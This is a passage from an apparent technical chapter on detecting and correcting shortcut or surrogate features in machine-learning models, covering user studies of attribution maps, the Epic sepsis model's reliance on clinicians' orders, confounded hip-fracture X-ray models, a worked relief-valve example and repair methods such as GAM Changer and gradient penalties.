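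*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeats the task with a stricter measure, how well people predict the model's output on new photographs. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), one group learned about the model with explanations, another without, and a third with maps of whatever naturally catches the eye, computed without reference to the model. These uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the model's output than having no map. This matters in practice because Clark and colleagues found that real attribution maps also highlight conspicuous watermarks that carry no information.

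Ribeiro and colleagues also tested crowd workers with no particular knowledge of machine learning. The workers compared the classifier of Christian and atheist messages, which had relied on words like "Posting", with a version trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words. The original was 94% accurate on its own test data but 57.3% accurate on a new collection of web pages, while the cleaned version scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Anyone going by test accuracy would have chosen the original, but workers who saw explanations of both models side by side usually chose the cleaned version. An analyst with only one model can't make this comparison.

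### Ratings of a flawed dog classifier

People found it harder to judge a single model. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog photographs with the model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers had trained one model on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and a canyon for beagles.

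| Attribution method | Normal model, mean (median) | Model trained on matching backgrounds, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 (4) | 2.35 (2) |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 (4) | 1.98 (2) |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 (3) | 3.05 (3) |

With integrated gradients, participants rated the flawed model at least as highly as the normal one. With the other two methods, they rated it much lower, though some still recommended it. For all three methods, most participants said the flawed model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 for the three methods, usually citing its wrong predictions.

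There were few such clues for the model that relied on backgrounds, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs. The lower ratings with gradient and SmoothGrad therefore suggest that people got some information from the maps. But a dog pasted onto a waterfall may look suspicious on its own, and no group rated the models without maps.

The later study by Adebayo and colleagues, whose similarity measures for maps appeared among the planted-shortcut experiments, added such a group. Its 200 participants ranged from machine-learning researchers (30) to people with no knowledge of the field (52). The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale, using SmoothGrad, TCAV, a ranking of influential training examples or the predictions alone. The median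 ratings were:

| Explanation | Unwarned, normal model | Unwarned, flawed model | Warned, normal model | Warned, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues report that unwarned participants did not conclusively reject the flawed model with any method, and that among warned participants, only those using TCAV conclusively rejected it. The warning may have helped TCAV users because someone who suspects a particular concept can look up its score.

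The methods differ less than this conclusion suggests. SmoothGrad and TCAV users both rated the flawed model one point below the normal one, with or without a warning. The warning lowered TCAV users' ratings of both models by a point, which brought the flawed one down to 2. Training examples did not lead users to rate the two models differently. A one-point difference in medians is weak evidence on its own, since warned participants who saw no explanation rated the flawed model one point above the normal one.

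### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

The best evidence on tabular data comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues altered census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They replaced age with 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners. Analysts often fill in missing values with the average, and here it made being 38 a shortcut for a high income, so the predictions spiked at that age.

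Of eleven people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company, six explored the shape functions of an additive model and five explored SHAP plots of boosted trees. The researchers asked them directly about the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem. Four of the eleven noticed it. Only three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education, which splits the attributed importance between them. The participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

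Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions about it. About two-thirds of all respondents considered the model ready for deployment. Many had misread the charts. Only 1.9% could accurately say what the score axis of a dependence plot or shape function represented, and nearly half did not understand it at all.

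Shape functions were easier to read than SHAP plots, and people using them were more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled. But every participant had one of the two tools, so the survey can't show whether either made people trust the model more than they would have with neither.

Participants who read the charts more accurately gave lower deployment ratings, as did those with more experience. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) provides experimental support, from studies in which non-experts used LIME, SHAP and three other tools to examine biased models. Making the charts easier to understand led people to perceive more bias and trust the models less. Trust rose when the model was fairer, which suggests that people were not simply becoming suspicious of everything. However, it also rose when only the chart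 was changed to make the bias less apparent, so a designer can increase trust without fixing the model.

### Fraud analysts and eight kinds of Shapley value

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice between Shapley definitions matters to the people who use them. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews on five datasets, including real card payments. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, then decided whether the case was risky. The study compared eight Shapley definitions with showing no explanation.

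No definition reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and the uncertainty was large enough to account for these differences. Conditional Shapley values multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, and interventional ones by 1.11. The paper describes the increase in confidence as consistent, although one definition multiplied the odds by only 1.02.

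The contrast matters when looking for shortcuts because conditional scores can be nonzero for a feature that the model ignores. In this study, conditional scores made people more confident but not more accurate. However, the study didn't include a planted shortcut, and deciding about one payment is a different task from judging a model.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. Ribeiro and colleagues counted the students who identified snow as a cue the model was using. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people would recommend the model, and in their 2020 study many participants saw that the attribution maps were wrong but did not firmly reject the model. Even in the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, three students still trusted the model at the end.

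The shortcuts also differed in how obvious they were. Snow is plainly not part of a wolf, and crowd workers needed only ordinary knowledge of religion to recognize an irrelevant word. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, workers marked words to remove from the atheism classifier. On average, 200 words were removed, and at least half of the workers had chosen 174 of them.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues draw on more than a hundred projects and report that developers often find errors by noticing a predictor that should not be useful. In their example, a model predicts police misconduct from records that include the later outcome of the investigation. An operational action, like the chemotherapy doses in the readmission model, is harder to catch this way because it looks like an ordinary predictor.

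A warning about shortcuts should help people spot them. The students in the husky experiment had something close to a warning, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose people familiar with spurious correlations and asked them directly how the model worked. But the 2022 ratings show that a general warning isn't enough when the explanation is hard to interpret.

The husky students also had the advantage of seeing counterexamples, cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The later version of that experiment used many more. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), half of the predictions in the evaluation were wrong, so people could not do well by assuming that the model was right. The dog-breed participants in 2020 had almost no counterexamples. However, people can't always find the cause of errors by looking at them. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people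 looked at many mistakes by a newsgroup classifier without noticing the serious problems in its data.

The role of expertise is less clear. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience tended to be more cautious. But one person with two months' experience questioned the age spike, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in a scrambled chart. In the fraud study, professional analysts were about as accurate as the other participants, though most of the datasets were unrelated to fraud.

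Recognizing a surrogate requires knowing how people respond to a hazard, which machine-learning courses don't teach. Yet researchers tend to recruit participants from computer science. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, reports six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked a model's concepts as spurious. Researchers did not ask doctors to find a treatment that stood in for an illness, or plant operators to find a valve that stood in for pressure, in any of the studies described here.

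### Stories that fit any chart

Noticing an odd bar helps little if the reader then explains it away. One data scientist in the study by Kaur and colleagues said of the spike at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages in the data with the SHAP plot, found that they agreed, and said, "All's good!" But the error was in the data, so the two were bound to agree.

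Survey participants also supplied their own justifications. One approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit, although the model was predicting yearly income. Another looked at a chart with scrambled feature names and thought what it showed about education, marriage and race made sense. People can justify even a mislabeled chart, so a convincing justification is weak evidence that the model is sound.

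People looking for surrogates have the same weakness. Doctors explained the low risk of asthma patients by the care those patients received, and they may well have been right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the pattern. People can find a similar explanation for almost any surprising result. Given the relief valve's score of +14.3 points, an engineer would say that operators open the valve when pressure builds up. Had the score been −14.3, the same engineer could have said that opening the valve relieves the pressure. Because the engineer could easily explain either sign, finding an explanation for the observed one is only weak evidence that the explanation is true.

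Analysts can limit this by writing down which features they expect to matter, and in which direction, before they open the chart. A participant in the study by Kaur and colleagues similarly said that without a hypothesis "it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me". A written prediction makes it harder to claim that a surprising result was expected all along, but it can't show which explanation of the result is correct.

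## Testing a suspected surrogate

A suspicious attribution usually has several possible explanations, and a test is useful only if they predict different results. Analysts should therefore list the explanations, and what each one predicts, before they run any tests. In the relief-valve example, an open valve raised the predicted risk of an accident by 14.3 points. In a model with more features than the valve alone, such a score would have at least four possible explanations:

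- The model doesn't rely on the valve, and the attribution method gave it credit that belongs to a correlated feature.
- Operators open the valve in response to a hazard, and opening it lowers the risk, as at plant A in the earlier comparison.
- Opening the valve causes accidents, and operators open it at random, as at plant B.
- Operators open the valve in response to a hazard, but it has no effect, as at plant C.

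If the model doesn't rely on the valve, editing the valve's entry will not change the prediction. If operators stopped opening the valve, the accident rate would rise at plant A, fall at plant B and stay the same at plant C. Editing an entry takes minutes, but changing how a plant operates can take months, so it makes sense to start with tests that need only the model and existing records.

### Changing the feature and watching the output

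The quickest test is to edit the suspected feature in existing records, rerun the model and see how much its predictions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues did this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) with a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Most patients have their creatinine measured in the morning, along with many other blood tests. Patients who need closer monitoring often have extra samples taken at other hours, with fewer accompanying tests. The time of day and the choice of tests could therefore both be surrogates for doctors' concern.

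The researchers trained 15 versions of the network, using three designs and five random starting points for each. On ordinary test data, the versions performed almost equally well, scoring between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. They then shifted each patient's record by a fixed number of hours, so that everything seemed to happen at a different time of day. In a further test, they also removed all blood tests except a basic panel of seven that includes creatinine.

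Accuracy fell, and the versions no longer performed almost equally well, especially when the researchers made both edits. In two versions that differed only in their random starting point, the same edits changed the predicted risks by very different amounts. The edits moved many predictions across the alert threshold, mostly at different points in the patients' records for the two versions.

D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for cases where the data and training procedure don't determine which of many equally accurate models will result. An analyst therefore has to test the exact model a hospital will use, and test it again after retraining. An attribution plot for one version is a poor guide to what another version relies on.

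Editing a feature shows that a model relies on it, but not whether the model should. D'Amour and colleagues note that kidney function varies over the day and that the removed blood tests contain real information about patients' health, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from legitimate signals. Changing the valve's entry from open to shut lowers the prediction from 20.6% to 2.3% at all three plants.

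### Retraining without the feature

Retraining without a feature shows whether a model needs it to be accurate, but not whether the existing model relies on it. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the time of day, it was as accurate as the originals, so the original models had relied on information they didn't need. Someone who had only tried retraining might have concluded that the time of day didn't affect the original models' predictions.

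Even if accuracy is unchanged, the new model may still rely on a surrogate, because other features can replace the one removed. The kidney model could still get some information about the hour from the set of tests doctors had ordered, much as the profiles in the tokamak model could replace the heating settings. The new model's attributions are therefore worth checking for a second surrogate. A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because it can result from removing a cause, a surrogate or a suppressor.

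### Cutting off the data before the action

Records often show when people acted, so an analyst can discard all data from that moment on and test how well the model predicts from earlier data. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) did this for the Epic Sepsis Model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-record software, developed the model to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that requires early treatment. The model uses a form of logistic regression to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

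The model's features and its label both gave reason to suspect a surrogate. The features included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The label therefore partly recorded what clinicians did.

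Kamran and colleagues analysed the scores from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 in which the patient developed sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that staff had recognized sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) and a lactate test (a test for poor oxygen supply to the organs). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time and repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6.

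| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that staff had recognized sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff had ordered anything, the scores ranked patients no better than chance. The AUC was 0.53 when the researchers excluded only scores that came after a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they excluded only scores that came after an order for fluids.

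Some of this drop may be unrelated to clinicians' suspicion, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. Patients with sepsis typically had 22 orders on record at the first sign of recognition and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.09 of that came from earlier and scarcer data and 0.06 from losing the traces of clinicians' actions. This split is rough, partly because nursing scores can also reflect staff concern.

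The test is better at showing whether a model gives early warning than at explaining why it doesn't. A model that can't rank patients before staff act gives no early warning, whatever the reason. In Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*, study co-author Jenna Wiens says she suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

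The researchers found this problem by looking at timing rather than feature attributions. They needed only the stored scores and the times of the orders, so they could test a proprietary model without knowing how it worked. A SHAP plot with antibiotics near the top could have raised the same suspicion, but it wouldn't have shown how little accuracy remained when only scores from before staff acted were counted.

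A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had found benefits from the same model, including 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. These benefits don't rule out a surrogate, because an alert might speed up treatment even if it depended on a test that a doctor had already ordered. The evidence on deaths is also weak. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that the 44% comes from a before-and-after study that identified sepsis from billing codes, so the hospital may simply have begun to detect milder cases. A randomized study in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, provides better evidence of benefit. Patients whose clinicians received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive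 and out of hospital than patients who received usual care.

### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a new version in 2022, based on decision trees that hospitals can adapt to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four American health systems with a similar cut-off. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 before the onset of sepsis to 0.80–0.90 before clinicians recognized it. In August 2025, 95 organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

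The small drop is less reassuring than it looks because the study used Sepsis-3, a research definition that counts an infection as suspected only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. This definition already ties the onset of sepsis to the actions that the cut-off is meant to exclude, so the cut-off has less to remove. Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that the definition leaves out cases that staff never treated. Their results therefore can't show whether the model finds patients whom doctors would miss.

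Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at nine hospitals without showing clinicians the scores, so the model couldn't influence what they ordered. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89, and it didn't fall when the researchers excluded scores calculated after an order for cultures or antibiotics. But they set the onset of sepsis at the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first, so this cut-off excluded almost no scores. Excluding scores calculated after the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75. A second measure, which depends on how common sepsis is among the patients analysed, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests the lactate cut-off also changed which patients were compared, so the lower AUC may not be due only to lost information.

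The result also depends on whether the model is evaluated by patient or by individual prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 using the hourly scores. An analyst should therefore use the same unit before and after a cut-off, because a change of unit could be mistaken for the effect of a surrogate.

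Developers can also restrict a model to early data from the start. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, predicted sepsis from information available for nearly every emergency patient on arrival, before doctors order tests. They wanted to avoid a model predicting low risk because no one has ordered tests, and then reassuring the doctor who should have ordered them. The AUC was 0.77 on held-out patients, and 0.83 for a model that also used a record of major illnesses and the answers to three yes-or-no questions.

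### Comparing matched cases

If the suspected confounder was recorded, an analyst can compare cases that have the same value of it. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The dataset had 23,557 images from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. It also included five patient traits, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures, such as which scanner was used and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

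A model could predict all 19 of these variables from the image better than chance, and it identified the scanner almost perfectly. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 from the image. The image model may therefore have been detecting the circumstances of the X-ray instead of the fracture.

Badgeley and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the test set. They paired the 207 test images that showed a fracture with images that didn't but were increasingly similar in other respects.

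| How the researchers chose images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar in all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Also similar in hospital variables | 0.53 |

With full matching, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59). Matching on age and sex alone would have suggested the model was sound. A matched comparison that finds no problem therefore rules out only the confounders the analyst matched on.

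The researchers repeated the test on another group's hip-fracture model, trained on Australian emergency patients, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. Matching therefore doesn't necessarily make the task impossible, although the Australian data had fewer variables to match on. That model also zoomed in on the hip at high resolution, whereas the New York model shrank each whole image to 299 by 299 pixels and summarized it in ten numbers, which may have removed visible signs of the fracture. The New York model's drop to chance is strong evidence that it depended on such cues, but it doesn't show that X-ray models in general do.

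Matching can't correct for an unrecorded confounder, which is the usual difficulty with a surrogate. At the chemical plant, someone would first have to measure the pressure. Matching on a consequence of the action would also be a mistake, because it could hide part of the action's effect, as adjusting for "interactions" did in the SHAP tutorial.

### Another site or a new policy

A surrogate depends on how people respond to a hazard, so its association with the outcome may change in places where people respond differently. Testing at another hospital exposed shortcuts in the pneumonia and COVID-19 models. But a drop in performance at a new site can have other causes. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the new Epic model's AUC varied by 0.10 between health systems, even though each had adapted the model to its own records. The AUC was lowest at the hospitals with the most complex patients.

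Good results at a new site don't rule out a surrogate either, because people may respond to the hazard in the same way everywhere, as with chest drains. An average can also hide failures. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis describes research in which the model with the best average accuracy could be the worst on 6% to 75% of the data from a new setting. The researchers searched for groups of cases in which the ranking of models reversed, so these figures don't measure how often a model fails.

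Changing the policy at the same site is often more informative, because the equipment and the hazards stay the same. Suppose operators become more cautious and open the valve in half of the safe batches instead of 5%. At plant A, the accident rate with an open valve would fall from 20.6% to 8.4%, because most of the batches with an open valve would now be safe. At plant C, it would fall to 8.9%. At plant B, where there are no hazardous batches and the valve itself causes the accidents, the rate would stay at 20.6% however often operators opened the valve. The change would therefore show whether the valve is a surrogate, but it would give little evidence about whether opening the valve helps. Testing that requires changing the policy in hazardous batches.

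### Random variation in the action

Assigning the action at random removes its link with any hazard, including those nobody has thought of. This is the most conclusive test, but it is often unacceptable. At plant A, for instance, random assignment would leave the valve shut in most of the hazardous batches.

Analysts can sometimes use variation that already exists. Suppose a plant assigns batches to two crews without regard to the batches' condition. Both crews open the valve in 5% of safe batches, but the first crew opens it in 90% of hazardous batches and the second in only 50%. At plant B, which has no hazardous batches, the crews open the valve at random, the first in 22% of batches and the second in 14%. The first crew would have an accident rate of 6.3% at every plant, while the second would have a rate of 8.3% at plant A, 4.8% at plant B and 6.3% at plant C. Because the analyst compares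 crews rather than valve positions, the operators' reasons for opening the valve in a particular batch don't distort the result.

This works only if the crews get similar batches and differ in nothing else that affects accidents. The analyst would also need about 2,700 batches per crew to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at plant A with a conventional significance test.

### Comparing models trained after the association was broken

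If records from a lottery exist, an analyst can train a second model on them and compare its attributions with the original model's. The SHAP value of an open valve would fall from +14.3 points to −3.9 at plant A and to zero at plant C, but would stay at +14.3 at plant B.

Researchers who have no such records often discard examples until the feature and the label are unrelated, as OSCAR does for its reference network. Unlike a lottery, this removes the association even when it comes from a real effect. After balancing, the valve would score about zero at all three plants. The comparison can show how much the original model relied on the association, but not what produced it.

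Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test for attributes that can be both a shortcut and a legitimate risk factor, such as age. They train many versions of a model, each with a second task of predicting the patient's age. A setting determines whether training rewards or penalizes the model's internal features for containing information about age. They then check whether versions with more information about age also have larger differences in error rates between age groups. They call an effect of age a shortcut if it makes these differences larger without considerably improving accuracy.

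Researchers trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Versions with more information about age tended to be slightly less fair (correlation 0.22). When the researchers dropped examples so that patients with fluid were on average about 11 years older than the others, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, there was no significant correlation. The test therefore responded as it should to a shortcut of known strength.

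As in the OSCAR experiments, finding that a model encoded an attribute was weak evidence that it relied on that attribute. Some versions of the model could predict age about equally well, but their performance varied with age by 1.6% per decade after training on balanced data and by 47% per decade after training on the data with the larger age gap.

Brown and colleagues also examined a model that recognizes acne and performs worse in older patients. They concluded that a shortcut was not the cause, because the correlation was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). But the correlation was 0.18, almost as large as the 0.22 that they took as evidence of a shortcut in the chest X-rays. It would be safer to call the acne result inconclusive.

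### Which tests would expose the relief valve

The table shows what each test would find at the three plants if the valve's position were the model's only feature. Percentages in the rows on the new policy and the lottery are accident rates.

| Test | Plant A: valve lowers risk | Plant B: valve causes accidents | Plant C: valve has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the entry from open to shut | Prediction falls to 2.3% | Prediction falls to 2.3% | Prediction falls to 2.3% |
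| Retrain without the valve | AUC falls to 0.50 | AUC falls to 0.50 | AUC falls to 0.50 |
| Use only data from before the valve opened | AUC falls to 0.50 | AUC falls to 0.50 | AUC falls to 0.50 |
| Match accident and accident-free batches on pressure | AUC falls to 0.45 | AUC stays at 0.77 | AUC falls to 0.50 |
| Open the valve in half of the safe batches | Open 8.4%, shut 3.3% | Open 20.6%, shut 2.3% | Open 8.9%, shut 2.8% |
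| Open the valve by lottery | Open 5.8%, shut 10.8% | Open 20.6%, shut 2.3% | Open 6.3%, shut 6.3% |
| Retrain on the lottery's records | SHAP value −3.9 | SHAP value +14.3 | SHAP value 0 |

Editing the entry, retraining and cutting off the data give the same result at every plant, so none of them can show that the valve is a surrogate. Matching on pressure leaves the AUC unchanged at plant B, where the pressure is always normal and operators open the valve at random, but lowers it at the other two plants. Matching can therefore show that the valve is a surrogate and whether opening it helps. Installing a pressure gauge would therefore be a sensible next step, since it doesn't require operators to leave the valve shut in a dangerous batch.

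The cut-off may still be enough for some decisions. If the plant wants a system that warns operators before they notice a problem, an AUC of 0.50 before operators act is reason enough to reject this model. To decide whether operators should open the valve more often, the plant needs the pressure measurements or a comparison such as the one between crews.

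## Correcting a model that relies on a shortcut

The simplest correction for a tabular model is to delete the suspected column and retrain. But other columns may carry the same information. In the kidney model, for example, the set of tests ordered could still indicate the time of day.

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) demonstrates the problem with simulated salaries that depended on working hours and, separately, on sex. Sex and hours were highly correlated, and a model retrained without sex made the same predictions as before. The paper instead keeps the original model, splits it into a sum of terms for single features and combinations of features, and deletes every term that involves sex. This removed the direct effect of sex but kept the effect of hours. The method works only if the original model has separated the two effects. If a chemical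 plant logged both the position of its relief valve and the flow through its relief pipe, the two would be so closely correlated that a model could split their effect between them in any proportion. Deleting the valve's terms would then leave whatever part of the effect the model had assigned to the flow.

### Recording the cause or its measurements

The most thorough remedy for a surrogate is to record the cause it stands in for, which at plant A means installing a pressure gauge. The table compares three models that were fitted to the operators' records and then used while a lottery opened the valve in 22% of batches. The lottery leads to 970 accidents per 10,000 batches.

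| Model's features | AUC under the operators | AUC under the lottery | Accidents predicted under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve only | 0.77 | 0.45 | 630 |
| Pressure only | 0.86 | 0.90 | 630 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.91 | 970 |

The model in the second row uses pressure, the measurement that prompted operators to act, instead of valve position. It ranks batches well under either policy, but its risk estimates are accurate only if operators respond as they used to. It gives every hazardous batch a risk of 27.5%, which is correct when operators open the valve in 90% of them. Under the lottery, the true risk is 44.5%, and only the model with both features predicts the right number of accidents, because it has learned the risk for each combination of pressure and valve position.

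The valve's attribution also changes, but the change depends on the method. For a hazardous batch with an open valve, the valve's interventional SHAP value is now −10 points, in line with its protective effect. Its conditional SHAP value is +5.9 points, because an open valve is still a sign of high pressure. Someone who checked the corrected model with conditional values could wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

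In a hospital model, one correction could be to replace an antibiotic order with the vital signs that led to it. The vital signs usually capture only part of the reason for the order, since doctors also respond to things that nobody writes down. The fact that a measurement was taken can also be a surrogate, as with laboratory tests.

Developers can also restrict the inputs to data available before anyone acts, as in the sepsis model that used only information from a patient's arrival. This doesn't help if the label itself records what clinicians did, as in the first Epic model.

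### Editing a shape function

If the missing cause is unavailable, an expert can change the model by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models. It draws each shape function and lets the user select part of the curve, then flatten it, draw a straight line through it or force it to keep rising. After each edit, the program recalculates accuracy for all cases, for the affected cases or for a chosen subgroup. It also shows which other features set the affected cases apart and keeps a log of every edit.

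Wang and colleagues worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. They set the asthma term to zero, so a history of asthma no longer changes the prediction. They describe this as giving asthma patients an average risk, and call the edit conservative because one could argue that the risk should be above average.

The size of the gap depends on how much the extra care helped. If doctors were right about the cause, the 20% lower odds of death with asthma in these records combine the harm done by asthma with the benefit of the care. Setting the term to zero is correct only if asthma itself did no harm and the care accounts for the whole 20%. If the care lowered the odds by 40%, asthma patients without it would have odds of 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times those of other patients, and the edited model would still underestimate their risk. The records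 contain nothing about treatment, so they can't show how much the care helped. The edit also leaves the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain unchanged, and these may reflect extra care too.

Other edits to the pneumonia model smoothed the jump in risk between the ages of 86 and 87 and removed a fall in risk after 100. The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, disproportionately women. It made the model misclassify two more patients, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Wang, Kale and colleagues reported in *GAM CHANGER* (2021) that boosted trees and random forests trained on these records also had the fall after 100, but it is harder to see in those models.

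Those accuracy figures don't show whether an edit is right. The records contain the effects of past treatment, so removing a treatment effect from the model can make it less accurate on those records but safer in use. The decision therefore depends on judgement, which varies from person to person. Seven data scientists tried the program on a loan model that gave applicants with very little debt a lower chance of repaying. Five thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one to keep the curve consistent and the other to avoid penalizing people without debt. One participant warned, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

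Researchers in other fields have also edited models by hand. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes editing two of the three single-feature curves in an additive model that finds overshooting tops in satellite images. Overshooting tops are the domes that strong storms push up above their clouds.

### Penalizing reliance during training

Neural networks have no curves to edit, so most corrections change how they train. The "right for the right reasons" method by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) starts with a person marking the inputs that should not matter, such as the pixels of a watermark. The marks form a mask $A$, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if input $d$ is irrelevant for example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

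$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network assigns to that class. The second term is new, and penalizes the network according to how much its output would change if a marked input changed slightly. The third term discourages large weights $\theta$.

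Ross and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits after adding a grey square to a corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly and 55% of the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on the unaltered digits.

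The person doesn't need to mark every image. In a simpler experiment with coloured squares, marking about 5% of the images was enough to make the network switch from one rule to another. Marking only 50 images (0.2%) was enough when every training step included some of them.

Developers normally choose settings such as the penalty strength, $\lambda_1$, by accuracy on validation data, which are data set aside for comparing versions of a model. If these data contain the same shortcut, choosing by accuracy will favour a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. Above that range, the network stops learning the task.

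A variant of this method works without marked inputs. It trains a network, then trains another with a penalty for relying on the inputs to which the first was most sensitive, and repeats. An expert then chooses among networks that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits, the second network avoided the grey squares, but some reliance on them had returned by the last round.

A mask works only if the shortcut is confined to part of the image. A person can mark a token in the corner of an X-ray, but can't mark blur or a colour cast that affects every pixel.

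### Removing a direction inside the network

For shortcuts of that kind, the ClArC methods (short for class artifact compensation) work on the network's internal activity, which is a list of numbers for each image at each layer. They assume that the shortcut corresponds to one direction in the space of these numbers. Delzer and Bender describe the steps of the projective version, P-ClArC:

1. Choose a layer, and collect its activity for images of one class, some with the shortcut and some without. Using a single class keeps the real signal out of the comparison.
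2. Subtract the average activity without the shortcut from the average with it, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction $v$.
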